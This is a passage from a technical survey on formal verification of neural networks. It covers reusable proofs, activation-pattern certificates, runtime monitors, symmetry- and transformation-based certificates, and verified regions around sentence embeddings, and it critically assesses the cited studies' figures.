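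Their example includes a neuron that computes 5x₁ + 5x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, so its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If the first weight becomes 4, the value lies between 1.5 and 2.4 and still fits in a template with the original limits. If that weight becomes 6, the value can reach 2.6, so the template must be wider.

The result is sound only if the changed network's suffix is safe on the template and the abstract state computed with the changed prefix fits inside the template. FANC adjusts each template until it can prove the first condition, then checks the second for each query. Verification of quantized networks was up to 4.1 times as fast as with zonotopes alone, with a median of 1.55 times. The median for pruned networks was 1.48 times.

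Cheng and Yan also handle changed weights by checking separately that each new layer still maps one stored region into the next. These checks took 4.2% to 37.5% of the original time, counting only the slowest check because they can run in parallel.

FANC keeps the input region the same and changes the network, so its results don't show that proofs transfer between similar photographs. But its soundness conditions don't require the template to come from the same photograph as the query. A collection of templates built from thousands of images could therefore remain usable after a network update, which would spread the hours spent building it over many more queries.

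## Properties verified for a shared activation pattern

An activation pattern records only which neurons are on and which are off, whereas a box template limits how large each neuron's value can be. Two inputs can therefore share a pattern even if one produces values ten times as large as the other. If a verifier proves that the network classifies every input with a certain pattern as "7", the proof applies to any later input with that pattern, however different its pixels are.

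A full pattern gives the state of every neuron in the network, while a partial pattern fixes only some and leaves the others free. Branch-and-bound verifiers already use partial patterns internally. For example, each path through the search tree is a partial pattern in the verifier described in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024).

### Inputs with the same full pattern share a formula

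Fixing whether each neuron is on or off removes every max from the network's formula. Only multiplications and additions remain, and they combine into a single matrix W and a single list of constants b. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that every input x with the pattern then has the scores

F(x) = Wx + b.

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex region, because each neuron's state adds one linear inequality. *E-Globe* notes that a solver can find the exact optimum over such a region, so properties are easy to verify for a full pattern.

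The two-neuron network from the discussion of templates has h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0) and a margin of h₁ − 2h₂ − 1. It has four patterns, each with its own formula:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| On | On | 1 − x₁ + 3x₂ |
| Off | Off | −1 |
| Off | On | 1 − 2x₁ + 2x₂ |

Inputs that share a full activation pattern don't always share a class. For example, A = (1, 1), E = (1.5, 1.5) and (0.3, 0.3) all switch the first neuron on and the second off. The shared formula gives them margins of 1, 2 and −0.4, so the network classifies the first two as "cat" but not the third.

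Adding the condition x₁ + x₂ > 1 fixes this, because every input that has the pattern and meets the condition is classified as "cat". That includes E, whose region did not fit in A's template because its values were too large.

A partial pattern is sometimes enough to determine the class. If the first neuron is off, the margin is −2h₂ − 1, which is at most −1 whether the second neuron is on or off. This single condition holds for half of all possible inputs and proves that the network doesn't output "cat" for any of them.

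### Why two images rarely share a full pattern

Two inputs have different full patterns if even one neuron is in a different state. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and two similar images have a 99% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the rest. Only about one such pair in 23,000 would agree on all 1,000. Real neurons are correlated, so the true rate may be higher, but Gopinath and colleagues expect a full pattern to cover only one input and perhaps a few others very close to it.

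Their results on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, support this. They studied a network with 300 neurons and only a few input values. Among 5,532 inputs for which the network gave the same advice, they apparently found 3,600 different patterns over the first five layers, or about 1.5 inputs per pattern. Networks that classify photographs have far more neurons and input values, so exact matches should be even rarer.

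### Regions learned from labelled data

The earlier tool *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups inputs without using activations. It divides labelled inputs into clusters of nearby points, splitting any cluster with mixed labels until each has a single label. Each cluster has a centre and a radius large enough to reach its farthest member. A verifier then checks each cluster's region for each wrong label separately, since a network might misclassify a green traffic light as yellow but never as red.

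Once a cluster is verified, the result applies to any later input that falls inside it. On handwritten digits and ACAS Xu, the tool found some regions that were safe against every wrong label and others that were safe only against particular ones. But the regions are balls in input space, and the method tends to produce small ones. It therefore has the same difficulty as certified radii in transferring a result between two images of the same class with very different pixels.

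The 2019 work instead groups inputs by their activation patterns in the network's hidden layers. One of its two methods starts with the full pattern of a single input and removes the constraints on neurons, beginning with the last layer. After each change, a verifier checks whether the remaining pattern still guarantees the same class for every input that matches it.

The other method uses one layer and many inputs. It records which of the layer's neurons each input switches on, then trains a decision tree to predict the class from these states. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern, such as "neuron 3 on, neuron 8 off". If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method adds the other neuron states that all the matching inputs share and runs the verifier again.

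For ACAS Xu, one such pattern at layer 5 matched 109,417 of 384,221 inputs. The verifier could prove it only after two rounds of added conditions, so the proved version may cover fewer. Gopinath and colleagues then used the pattern to split a larger proof in two:

1. Every input in the query's region produces the pattern.
2. Every input with the pattern gets the required advisory.

The two halves of the proof took 2 and 5 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. A later query about the same advisory could reuse the second half and would need a new proof only of the first. That first half is the same containment check used for templates, but with a pattern instead of a box.

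### How far verified balls reach

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, tested whether certificates around known images ever cover new ones. They computed the largest pixel difference between each pair of MNIST images with the same label. For every digit, even the closest pair differed by clearly more than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition.

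Better verifiers would not close this gap. In one example, the nearest training image to a handwritten 1 was 0.53 away, but there was an adversarial example only 0.2 away, so no sound verifier could certify a radius large enough to connect the two images. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that balls of radius 0.2 covered none of the 10,000 test images.

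These results come from networks with ordinary training. But the robustly trained digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had certified radii of 0.4, slightly more than the distance between the closest MNIST test images, so its certified balls might include a few neighbouring images.

### One pattern for a whole digit

In 2022, Geng and colleagues instead found one partial pattern for each digit, using neurons from all the hidden layers. They ran every training image of the digit through the network and counted how often each neuron was on. With a tolerance δ of 0.99, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it was on for at least 99% of the images, and off if it was off for at least 99%. It leaves all other neurons free.

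Lowering δ lets more neurons into the pattern, which makes the pattern harder to match. Adding up their counts over all ten digits gives the following totals for the 10,000 test images:

| Tolerance δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, only 78% of images match the pattern, because each neuron can have different exceptions. If 20 neurons each deviated from the pattern on a different 1% of the images, 20% of the images would fail to match. The formal definition of the tolerance requires at least a share δ of the class to follow the pattern, but the counting method doesn't ensure this.

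Geng and colleagues use Marabou, a complete verifier, to check two main properties. The first is that every possible input with the pattern gets the right class. The second requires this only for inputs with the pattern that also lie inside a ball around a reference image. The pattern makes the search easier in both cases because the verifier no longer has to consider two states for each neuron in the pattern.

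For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, Marabou produced a full proof for the first question on a network with four layers of 256 neurons. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The paper's abstract gives 84% for MNIST, but the proof without a ball covers only this digit.

For the second question, they took seven benchmark images with known adversarial examples within 0.05. When restricted to inputs with the pattern, the verifier could prove robustness for all seven images at 0.05 and for six at 0.3. The adversarial examples are still inside the balls, but the proofs don't cover them because they don't have the pattern, so the networks are no more robust around these images than before.

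For the seventh image, a 9, the verifier found an input within 0.3 of the image that had the mined pattern for 9 but that the network classified as a 4. The pattern for 9 therefore does not guarantee the class by itself.

### Shrinking a pattern to cover more inputs

At δ = 0.99, the patterns include about 700 of the network's 1,024 neurons, and many of these may be unnecessary for the proof. The 2024 paper looks for a minimal pattern, meaning that no neuron can be removed from it without breaking the proof.

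Its simplest algorithm frees one neuron at a time and reruns the verifier on the property. If the proof fails or takes more than five minutes, the algorithm puts the neuron back into the pattern. One pass is enough if the verifier resolves every query, because freeing a neuron can only enlarge the region, so a neuron that was necessary earlier is still necessary after others are freed.

Two faster algorithms make fewer verifier calls but give up some coverage. One frees random groups of neurons. The other generates adversarial images from the training images and keeps only the neurons whose state in at least one adversarial image differs from the pattern. The resulting pattern excludes those adversarial images but may not exclude others, so the verifier still has to check it.

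| Method | Neurons for digits 0, 1, 4 | Verifier calls | Test images of the digit that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751, 745, 712 | 1 each | 71.5%, 70.1%, 75.2% |
| One neuron at a time | 480, 491, 506 | 751, 745, 712 | 98.8%, 98.6%, 97.5% |
| Random groups | 532, 559, 562 | 33, 27, 25 | 93.0%, 93.7%, 93.6% |
| Guided by attacks | 618, 630, 699 | 15, 18, 21 | 81.3%, 85.5%, 84.1% |

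A smaller network for breast-cancer diagnosis gave similar results. Shrinking its two activation patterns from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32 raised the share of test cases that matched from about 81% to 95%.

Activation patterns can be compared with balls more directly on the ACAS Xu network, because a two-dimensional slice of its inputs can be drawn as a map. Geng and colleagues looked at the part of the map where the advice is "weak left". Balls around three reference points covered 4.2% of it, and separate patterns for the three points and their neighbourhoods covered 7.6%. Patterns that combined information from several inputs covered more. A single pattern shared by all three points covered 10.6%, a pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.4%, and shrinking that pattern raised the figure to 32.4%.

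The MNIST gains are harder to trust. The original patterns match fewer images here than in 2022, when they matched 79%, 84% and 78% for the same digits and tolerance, so the improvement may look larger than it is. The appendix also repeats the pattern sizes and most of the coverage figures for digits 0, 1 and 4 under other digits, which looks like a copying error.

It is also unclear whether the verifier proved each property for every input that matches the pattern or only for matching inputs within a ball, since the 2024 definition accepts both. Any proof that used a ball doesn't cover images that match the pattern but lie outside the ball. The pattern for 9 is listed as verified, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 counterexample unless the proof used a ball or the two patterns differed.

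Geng and colleagues also estimate that shrinking the activation patterns made the MNIST regions between a million and a billion times larger in volume. In 784 dimensions, widening a box by only 2.7% in every pixel multiplies its volume by about a billion.

### What a new input inherits

To use a proved pattern on a new input B, the user runs the network on B, records the states of the neurons in the pattern, and compares them with the stored pattern for the predicted class. If they match, the proved property applies to B.

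This adds almost nothing for B alone, because the property is that the network outputs "1", and running the network on B already shows that. The 84% of unseen 1s that Geng and colleagues describe as formally verified is best understood as evidence that the proved region includes real images, which the balls did not.

Matching an input to a pattern is more useful at an early layer, because the user can then return the class without running the remaining layers. Gopinath and colleagues tried this in 2019 on an eight-layer digit classifier. Checking patterns at the first pooling layer reduced running time by 22%, but accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03% because they had tested these patterns on sample images without proving them. Proved patterns would always return the same class as the full network.

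Inheriting local robustness requires checking that each neuron in the pattern stays in its required state throughout the input region around B, as with templates. In the two-neuron network, the proved pattern was "first on, second off" with x₁ + x₂ > 1. For B = (1.4, 0.6) and a radius of 0.1, the value entering the second neuron's ReLU stays between −0.4 and 0, so the neuron is always off and the proof covers the whole region. For C = (1.5, 0.5), the value ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. C itself has the pattern, but part of its region doesn't, and the proof doesn't cover that part.

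With the digit patterns, several hundred neurons would have to stay in the state the pattern requires across B's region. If they do, the region contains no adversarial examples, because any adversarial example near B must put at least one of those neurons in a different state. The coverage figures count single images, so they are only an upper limit on how many regions would pass this check.

### Monitors that recognise patterns but prove nothing

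Activation monitors also compare a new input's pattern with stored ones, but they do so to decide when to give a warning. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) stores the patterns that training images of each class produce at one layer. It also stores patterns that differ from one of these in up to a chosen number of neurons. The monitor gives a warning if a new input's pattern is not among those stored for its predicted class.

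The warning means that the network's decision is unlike those it made in training. That decision may still be right, and a decision with a familiar pattern may be wrong. No verifier has checked what the suffix does with any of the stored patterns. In the small network, a monitor that had recorded A would accept (0.3, 0.3) as familiar if the network labelled it "cat", and it cannot detect that the formula gives a negative margin there.

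*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) includes a proof about the monitor, not the network. The monitor also stores every pattern that a limited change at an earlier layer could produce, so that such changes don't trigger false warnings. The overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes other monitors that record the range of each neuron's values. Ranges recorded at a hidden layer resemble a box template, but they become one only after a verifier has proved the suffix safe for all values within them.

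Monitors need no verifier, so they can work with networks too large to verify. The 2018 design can store patterns for only about 200 neurons, so in larger layers it monitors the neurons that most affect the predicted class.

### When the pattern for 7 matches something else

A proof that a pattern implies "7" guarantees that the network classifies every input matching the pattern as a 7, but a person might label some of those inputs differently. At δ = 0.99, the pattern for 7 matched 809 of the 1,028 test images of a 7 and two images labelled as other digits.

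Geng and colleagues reply that the problem is in the labels. They show test images that match the pattern of a digit other than their label, including images labelled 2, 3 and 9 that the network classifies as 7, and argue that people would agree with the network. They say the patterns would separate the digits properly without such images. They also prove that at δ = 0.99 no input can match the patterns of two different digits.

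Their reply is plausible for some images, since MNIST does contain ambiguous digits. But they selected the examples themselves and report no test in which other people labelled the images. The group for 7 has three images, but only two matched the pattern at δ = 0.99, so at least one presumably came from the looser pattern at δ = 1. The proof that patterns don't overlap doesn't support the reply either, because an image of a 2 could match the pattern for 7 and no other.

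Of the 7,839 matches for real digits at δ = 0.99, only 24 (0.3%) were with the wrong digit's pattern. The 2024 tables don't give this error rate for the shrunken patterns, which would be a more important test because those patterns are broader and can match more images that the network misreads.

The larger problem is that the proved region may include inputs that aren't digits at all. It contains every arrangement of pixels that produces the pattern, and nobody has looked at more than a tiny sample. Metamers, which are noise-like images whose activations match those of a photograph, suggest that some of these inputs would be meaningless to people. It is therefore safer to call the pattern for 1 a sufficient condition for this network to answer "1" than a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit, as Geng and colleagues do.

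### Larger networks

On a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 neurons, the 2022 method had no usable pattern at δ = 1, so Geng and colleagues used lower tolerances. Each proof covered only inputs within a ball and ruled out only one wrong class. With δ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.12, ten times the smallest tested, they succeeded for three of seven images. On MNIST, patterns at that tolerance matched only 8% of test images, so the CIFAR-10 proofs may apply to few new images.

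For VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the 2024 paper estimates patterns over 8,192 neurons but proves nothing about them. The patterns found with attacks matched 23% to 41% of the test images in five classes, and no adversarial image matched them in a test with 100 attacks per photograph. But the attacks were designed only to change the class, and Sabour and colleagues showed that an attacker can also imitate another image's activations.

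Proving properties for these patterns without restricting inputs to a ball would be much harder than the VGG-16 queries in the 2026 competition, because a pattern alone allows every pixel to change.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents an updated tool for the decision-tree method. Its rules can use thresholds, such as "neuron 5 above 2,202.6", as well as on/off states. On a small convolutional digit classifier, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5, which matched 78% of the test images of that digit.

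That proof is weaker than it sounds. The rule applies to a layer of ten neurons, which are apparently the class scores. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other nine digits to be below 1,779, so the only thing left to prove is that 5 also scores higher than 9. The proof also covers only inputs whose pixels stay within the ranges seen in the matching training images, and a new image can match the rule but have pixels outside those ranges.

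A rule for the digit 2 at the previous layer, with 32 neurons, is a better test. It matched 18% of the test images of 2s. In 20 minutes, the verifier ruled out six of the nine wrong digits and timed out on the other three.

Gopinath and colleagues also applied the tool to CLIP, using 263,168 activation values from one layer. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP classifies a picture of a car or truck correctly, and tested the rules on held-out images rather than proving them. The rule for correct classification was right on 69 of the 103 images it matched, or 67.0%. Their figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 held-out images correctly, or 67.1%, so the rule did no better than assuming that CLIP is always right. The decision tree selected from over 260,000 values using fewer than 500 images, so it probably found coincidences in the training images.

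## Verifying a whole family of similar inputs at once

An activation pattern covers every input that produces it, including some that people would not recognise. A user can instead describe a family of similar inputs, such as every rotation of photograph A by up to 10 degrees, and ask a verifier to prove that the network assigns them all the same class. If photograph B belongs to the family, the proof already covers it, so no result needs to be transferred from A to B.

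### Networks with an exact symmetry

Some networks are designed to give the same answer to every member of a family. For example, a network that classifies clouds of points from a laser scanner may use only the distances between the points. Moving or rotating the whole cloud leaves those distances unchanged, so the network's answer can't change either.

Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, use such symmetries to enlarge a certificate. The transformations must form a group: applying any two in a row is equivalent to applying a single transformation in the group, and each has an inverse. The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs the group can transform it into. A network f is invariant under the group if it assigns the same class to all inputs in the same orbit.

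Suppose a certificate guarantees class c throughout a region R, and some transformation t moves a new input x′ into R. Then

f(x′) = f(t(x′)) = c.

The first equality holds because f is invariant, and the second because t(x′) lies in R. The certificate therefore extends to the orbit of every point in R.

Suppose a network ignores shifts and has a certified Euclidean radius of 0.5 around an input made of two points on a line, at 0 and 1. A new input has its points at 10.2 and 11.1, more than 14 away from the original. The points have moved by 10.2 and 10.1, and subtracting the average shift of 10.15 leaves 0.05 and −0.05. The remaining distance is 0.07, so the certificate covers the new input. If the new points were at 10 and 12, the remaining distance would be 0.71, which is outside the radius. For rotations, the user finds the rotation that best aligns the two point clouds, then measures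 the remaining distance.

If a network is invariant to shifts and rotations, an exactly shifted or rotated copy of a point cloud keeps the original's full certified radius. Shifts and rotations preserve distances, so a certified ball of radius 0.5 around the cloud becomes a certified ball of radius 0.5 around the copy. Without this invariance, the distance rule would reduce the radius by the distance between the cloud and its copy.

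The region R in their work comes from randomized smoothing, so the voting classifier must be invariant too. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that if the underlying network is invariant to shifts, rotations, reflections or reorderings of the points, the voting classifier is too. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so adding noise to a rotated cloud gives the same mixture of inputs as rotating a noisy one. They also derive larger certified regions than the orbit-based ones by accounting for the symmetry when they calculate the worst case. The difference can be large, but it is small when the noise is small.

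Training a network on rotated examples does not establish the first equality, because the proof requires f(x′) and f(t(x′)) to match for the particular x′. A network that is consistent on 99.9% of rotated inputs may be inconsistent on this one. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) cites evidence that trained networks are not invariant to simple geometric changes and that a slight rotation can make them misclassify an input.

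An approximate symmetry would be enough if someone proved a bound on how much it can change the margin. For example, if no transformation in the group can change any input's margin by more than 0.2, and the lowest margin in R is 0.5, then the margin at x′ is at least 0.3.

Photographs have few exact symmetries. Mirroring a square picture or giving it a quarter turn only rearranges its pixels, and a network that averages its scores over all four quarter turns is invariant to those turns, apart from rounding. A 10-degree rotation has to blend neighbouring pixels, so rotating a picture by 10 degrees and back blurs it. Exact symmetry may also be unwanted, since a digit classifier that is invariant to half turns can't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

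### Turning a range of rotations into a query

For a network without the right symmetry, a verifier has to check the whole range of transformations. Brightness is the easiest case because the images differ only in β, the amount added to every pixel. The verifier can therefore place a layer in front of the network that takes β as its only input and produces the brightened image.

Because β is one shared variable, its effects can cancel in later layers, as shared unknowns do in a zonotope. A box that lets each pixel vary independently would also include images in which some pixels get brighter while others get darker.

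Rotation is harder because a pixel's value can rise and fall many times as the angle changes. To compute a pixel of the rotated image, the software finds where that pixel came from in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the software takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. For example, a position a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 0.2 to one with value 0.6 gets the value 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. As the angle changes, the position moves along an arc across the original, and the average changes with the pixels around it.

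A verifier needs simple limits on that curve. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, point out that even a small rotation can give a pixel a wide interval, which makes plain interval bounds too loose. The older tool DeepG instead uses two sloping lines per pixel, one below the curve and one above it. It finds the lower line in three steps:

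1. It calculates the pixel's value at several sample angles and fits the closest straight line that lies on or below all of the samples.
2. It computes a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the curve and the line, which limits how fast the gap can change between samples.
3. It lowers the line far enough that the curve can't dip below it anywhere in the range.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 at 0, 1 and 2 degrees. The best line under these samples starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.05 per degree. At 1 degree, the pixel's value is 0.15 above the line. If this gap can change by at most 0.3 per degree, it can't fall below 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.15 anywhere in the range, so lowering the line by 0.15 makes it a sound lower bound. Splitting the range into 20 equal parts gives a smaller correction, because no angle is then more than 0.05 degrees from the middle of its part. If the smallest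 gap at those midpoints is 0, lowering the line by 0.015 is enough.

The two lines for every pixel define a region that contains all the rotated images and many others that no rotation produces. A standard verifier can propagate this region through the network. If verification fails, one of the extra images may be the cause, so the usual response is to split the range of angles and verify each part separately. This works well for one angle, but splitting three parameters, such as rotation, scale and shear, into 100 parts each would require a million queries.

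Batten and colleagues tightened the region by using several lines on each side of the curve. Their method resolved up to 32% more cases than earlier approaches on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The most recent work focuses on speed. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. Cohen and colleagues proved that the best line always touches at least one sample. Their tool, Super-DeepG, therefore uses a formula to calculate the best slope through each sample and keeps the best result. Graphics processors can do this for all pixels at once. Super-DeepG also replaces DeepG's repeated splitting in the third step with a fixed grid.

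They report speedups of up to 526 times with equivalent precision, and significant certification results on TinyImageNet with networks not specially trained for rotations. According to their comparison, the method by Batten and colleagues gives tighter regions but relies on mixed-integer programming, which scales poorly to large networks.

### Voting over transformed copies

Randomized smoothing can also cover a family of transformations by adding noise to the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels. In *TSS*, Li and colleagues classify an image by majority vote over randomly transformed copies. For a fixed photograph, a brightness change is a single number, so the smoothing formula gives a certified radius for that number. If the brightness noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and 90% of the copies get the leading class, the radius is 0.2 × 1.2816, or about 0.256. For a colour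 image 224 pixels square, a change of that size is a Euclidean distance of about 99, far larger than any pixel-noise certificate covers.

The calculation requires that two brightness changes in a row equal one larger change, which is true as long as the software doesn't cut values off at black or white. Li and colleagues call a transformation φ resolvable if, for any parameters α and β, there is a γ with

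φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ).

Brightness, contrast, translation and Gaussian blur meet this condition in their framework. Rotation and scaling don't, because each application blends pixels again.

For those, Li and colleagues combine smoothing with a bound on the interpolation error. They certify a Euclidean radius around copies of the image at many sample angles, then prove that every other angle gives an image inside one of the certified balls. This amounts to applying the distance rule from many certified images. For example, if the image changes by a Euclidean distance of at most 10 per degree and each copy has a certified radius of 0.5, samples slightly less than 0.1 degrees apart cover the range. A 60-degree range would need just over 600 samples.

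In 2021, this smoothing method certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified for all rotations within 30 degrees in either direction. Li and colleagues considered this the first nontrivial result of its kind on ImageNet at the time. Cohen and colleagues rejected smoothing for aircraft because its guarantee is probabilistic. Their results on TinyImageNet show how much deterministic verification has improved, but those images have only about a twelfth as many pixels as the usual ImageNet input.

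*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* describes a third approach, GeoRobust, which searches for the combination of transformations that most weakens the prediction. It can analyse large ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, because it only needs to run the network. Its theory guarantees that the search converges, but a search that stops early without finding an error is weaker evidence than a certificate.

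### Whether the second photograph is in the family

All these proofs cover images that software makes from photograph A. If B is a copy of A rotated by 4 degrees with the same software, a proof for rotations of up to 10 degrees covers B. It doesn't necessarily cover further rotations of B, even by 1 degree, because B's pixels have already been blended once.

A new photograph from a camera tilted by 4 degrees isn't in the family either, because it has different sensor noise and its corners show parts of the scene that were outside the first picture. The user could widen the family by also allowing every pixel of every rotated image to change by up to ε. To test whether B belongs, the user would look for the angle at which the rotated A is closest to B and check that no pixel differs by more than ε.

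This could work for a flat subject such as a road sign, if the differences in the corners don't matter or the user crops them out. But if the camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and uncover new parts of the background, which no rotation, scaling or shearing of A can reproduce.

### Paths through a generative model

A generative model can produce variations that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a turned head or a different hair colour. The model's decoder converts a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. An encoder does the reverse, at least approximately. If the encoder turns photographs A and B into the latent vectors a and b, the decoder can turn each point on the line between them,

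(1 − t)a + tb, with t from 0 to 1,

into an image. The result is a continuous series of pictures that changes gradually from a version of A into a version of B.

In *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021), Mirman and colleagues proposed verifying such series by treating the decoder and the classifier as one long network whose only input is t. If both consist of ReLU layers, the straight line in latent space becomes a chain of straight segments at each layer, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. The scores change linearly on each segment, so checking the margin at its two ends is enough.

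Suppose the combined network computes h = max(2t − 1, 0) and a margin of 0.6 − h. The margin stays at 0.6 until the only bend, at t = 0.5, then falls linearly to −0.4 at the end of the path. It reaches zero at t = 0.8, so the network keeps its class on exactly 80% of the path. Large networks may produce too many segments to follow one by one. Mirman and colleagues enclose groups of segments in boxes, which is sound but less precise.

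The proof covers images that the decoder produces, so the path runs from the decoder's reconstruction of A to its reconstruction of B. These reconstructions usually differ from the original images, and the certificate applies to A or B itself only if the verifier also allows for that difference.

The images in between depend on what the generator learned. A generator trained mostly on faces in daylight may turn a head correctly but never produce the shadows of a dim room, so the proof wouldn't cover them. The path may also pass through unrealistic images on the way from one dog to another, and a failure on those images wouldn't show that the classifier mishandles real dogs. People can inspect samples from the path for both problems, but no verifier can prove that the generator represents real variation correctly. Even with a perfect generator, the path is only a line, and a third photograph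 of the same dog will almost certainly not be on it.

### Drawing regions around sentences

For text, Casadio and colleagues build the family from examples. As in the competition's sentence benchmark, the verifier analyses only a small network that classifies vectors of 30 numbers, not the encoder that produces them. Their first dataset has 6,800 messages to a chatbot, some of which ask whether it is human. The second has 2,917 messages, about half of them medical questions. The aim is to recognise every question of both kinds, so that the chatbot can say it is a machine or decline to give medical advice.

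The study compared two kinds of region. A geometric region is a cube of fixed size around one sentence's vector. A semantic region is the smallest box around the vectors of a sentence and its variants, with the axes rotated to fit the vectors more closely. The variants include misspellings ("Are you a robt?"), word changes such as repeating a word, deleting one or changing its tense, and whole sentences reworded by a language model.

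Casadio and colleagues define "verifiability" as the share of regions that a verifier can prove, and "generalisability" as the share of newly generated variants that fall inside the regions. The table gives both for networks with ordinary training. The boxes in the third row use changed words for the chatbot data and rewordings for the medical data.

| Regions | Chatbot: proved | Chatbot: variants inside | Medical: proved | Medical: variants inside |
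|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around variants | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The first and last rows come from the incomplete verifier ERAN, and the middle two from Marabou, which is complete.

It is easy to verify the network on small cubes, but they contain almost no sentences. Of 11,209 new medical variants, only 10 fell inside one. Larger regions contain more sentences but also more points that the network misclassifies, so fewer proofs succeed.

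Boxes around variants improve this trade-off because their shape follows the data. For instance, if typing errors move a sentence by up to 0.2 along one axis and 0.01 along another, a box needs only those widths. A square that holds the same points has 20 times the area, and the network has to classify the extra space correctly as well. On the chatbot data, the larger cubes and the word boxes have almost the same average volume, so the word boxes' higher scores must come mainly from their shape.

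Robust training also helped, by much more than the change of shape on the chatbot data and by slightly less on the medical data. Casadio and colleagues trained networks on the worst points that an attack could find inside the boxes. This raised the share of word boxes proved on the chatbot data from 11.7% to 45.1%, and the share of reworded boxes proved on the medical data from 61.6% to 82.2%. Accuracy on test sentences dropped by about one percentage point. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the same medical boxes. Simply adding the variants to the training data didn't produce these gains and often made the regions harder to prove.

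### How many new sentences the proofs cover

The 47.7% in the table is the share of variants that fall inside any box, whether or not the verifier proved that box. The single box for the whole class has the highest share, 50.9%, although no verifier proved it. The share of variants that a proof covers must be lower than the table's figure wherever some of the boxes containing them are unproved.

A later experiment counted only proved boxes. It mixed misspellings, changed words and rewordings by the language model Vicuna, and used networks trained on attacks inside the boxes. For the best network on the chatbot data, 21.9% of the boxes were proved, and these contained 21.7% of the variants. On the medical data, the figures were 73.5% and 70.6%.

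These results may not measure generalisation. The test used 44,013 chatbot variants and 15,530 medical ones, the same numbers that Casadio and colleagues had generated to draw the boxes. A variant used to draw a box lies inside it by construction, so proving 70% of the boxes would cover about 70% of the variants. Reusing the same sentences would therefore produce the close agreement between the two shares in each pair. A better test would use paraphrases written by people who had not seen the generated ones.

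The choice of encoder made a large difference. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters gave the best results, while with a 2.7-billion-parameter encoder, the verifier proved only 11.6% of the chatbot boxes and 24.9% of the medical ones. The larger encoder spreads variants much more widely, so the boxes around them are far bigger.

### Sentences with the wrong meaning inside a proved box

One box in the chatbot experiment was supposed to contain only questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, but it also contained "You a chump", which the software had produced from "Are you a chump?". The proof therefore guarantees that the classifier will treat the insult as a question about the chatbot's identity.

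Casadio and colleagues measured how common such embedding errors are by counting the boxes that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. They found none on the medical data and at most 3 out of 3,400, or 0.09%, on the chatbot data. They conclude that the problem exists but is not severe in practice.

That conclusion is probably too optimistic. The number of errors changes with the network, which suggests that the error count covers only proved boxes, while the total of 3,400 covers all boxes. About 744 boxes were proved for the network with three errors, so the error rate among those would be 0.4%.

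A bigger problem is that the test checks only for variants of sentences that were originally in the wrong class. If Vicuna changes the meaning of a genuine question, the new sentence still counts as correct and even helps define the box. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of chatbot messages. One judged that 20% no longer fit their original label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. The sample is small and the two often disagreed about which sentences were wrong, but errors of this kind seem far more common than 0.09%.

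Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rewordings by discarding those whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original sentence's. This raised the share of proved boxes from 15.9% to 21.9% on the chatbot data and from 70.6% to 73.5% on the medical data. But the filter relies on the same encoder that produces the vectors, so it can't detect a change in meaning that the encoder doesn't capture. It can also discard a good rewording that the encoder places too far from the original, which makes the box easier to prove by leaving out a difficult case.

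### Proofs over lists of sentences

Other methods avoid part of the embedding gap by defining the family as a list of permitted word changes. A sentence of 20 words with five choices for each has about 95 trillion versions, too many to run one at a time. Jia and colleagues' 2019 method draws a box around the vectors of the permitted words at each position and propagates all the boxes through the network. If the proof succeeds, it covers every sentence these changes can produce, because the verified network takes the words themselves as input.

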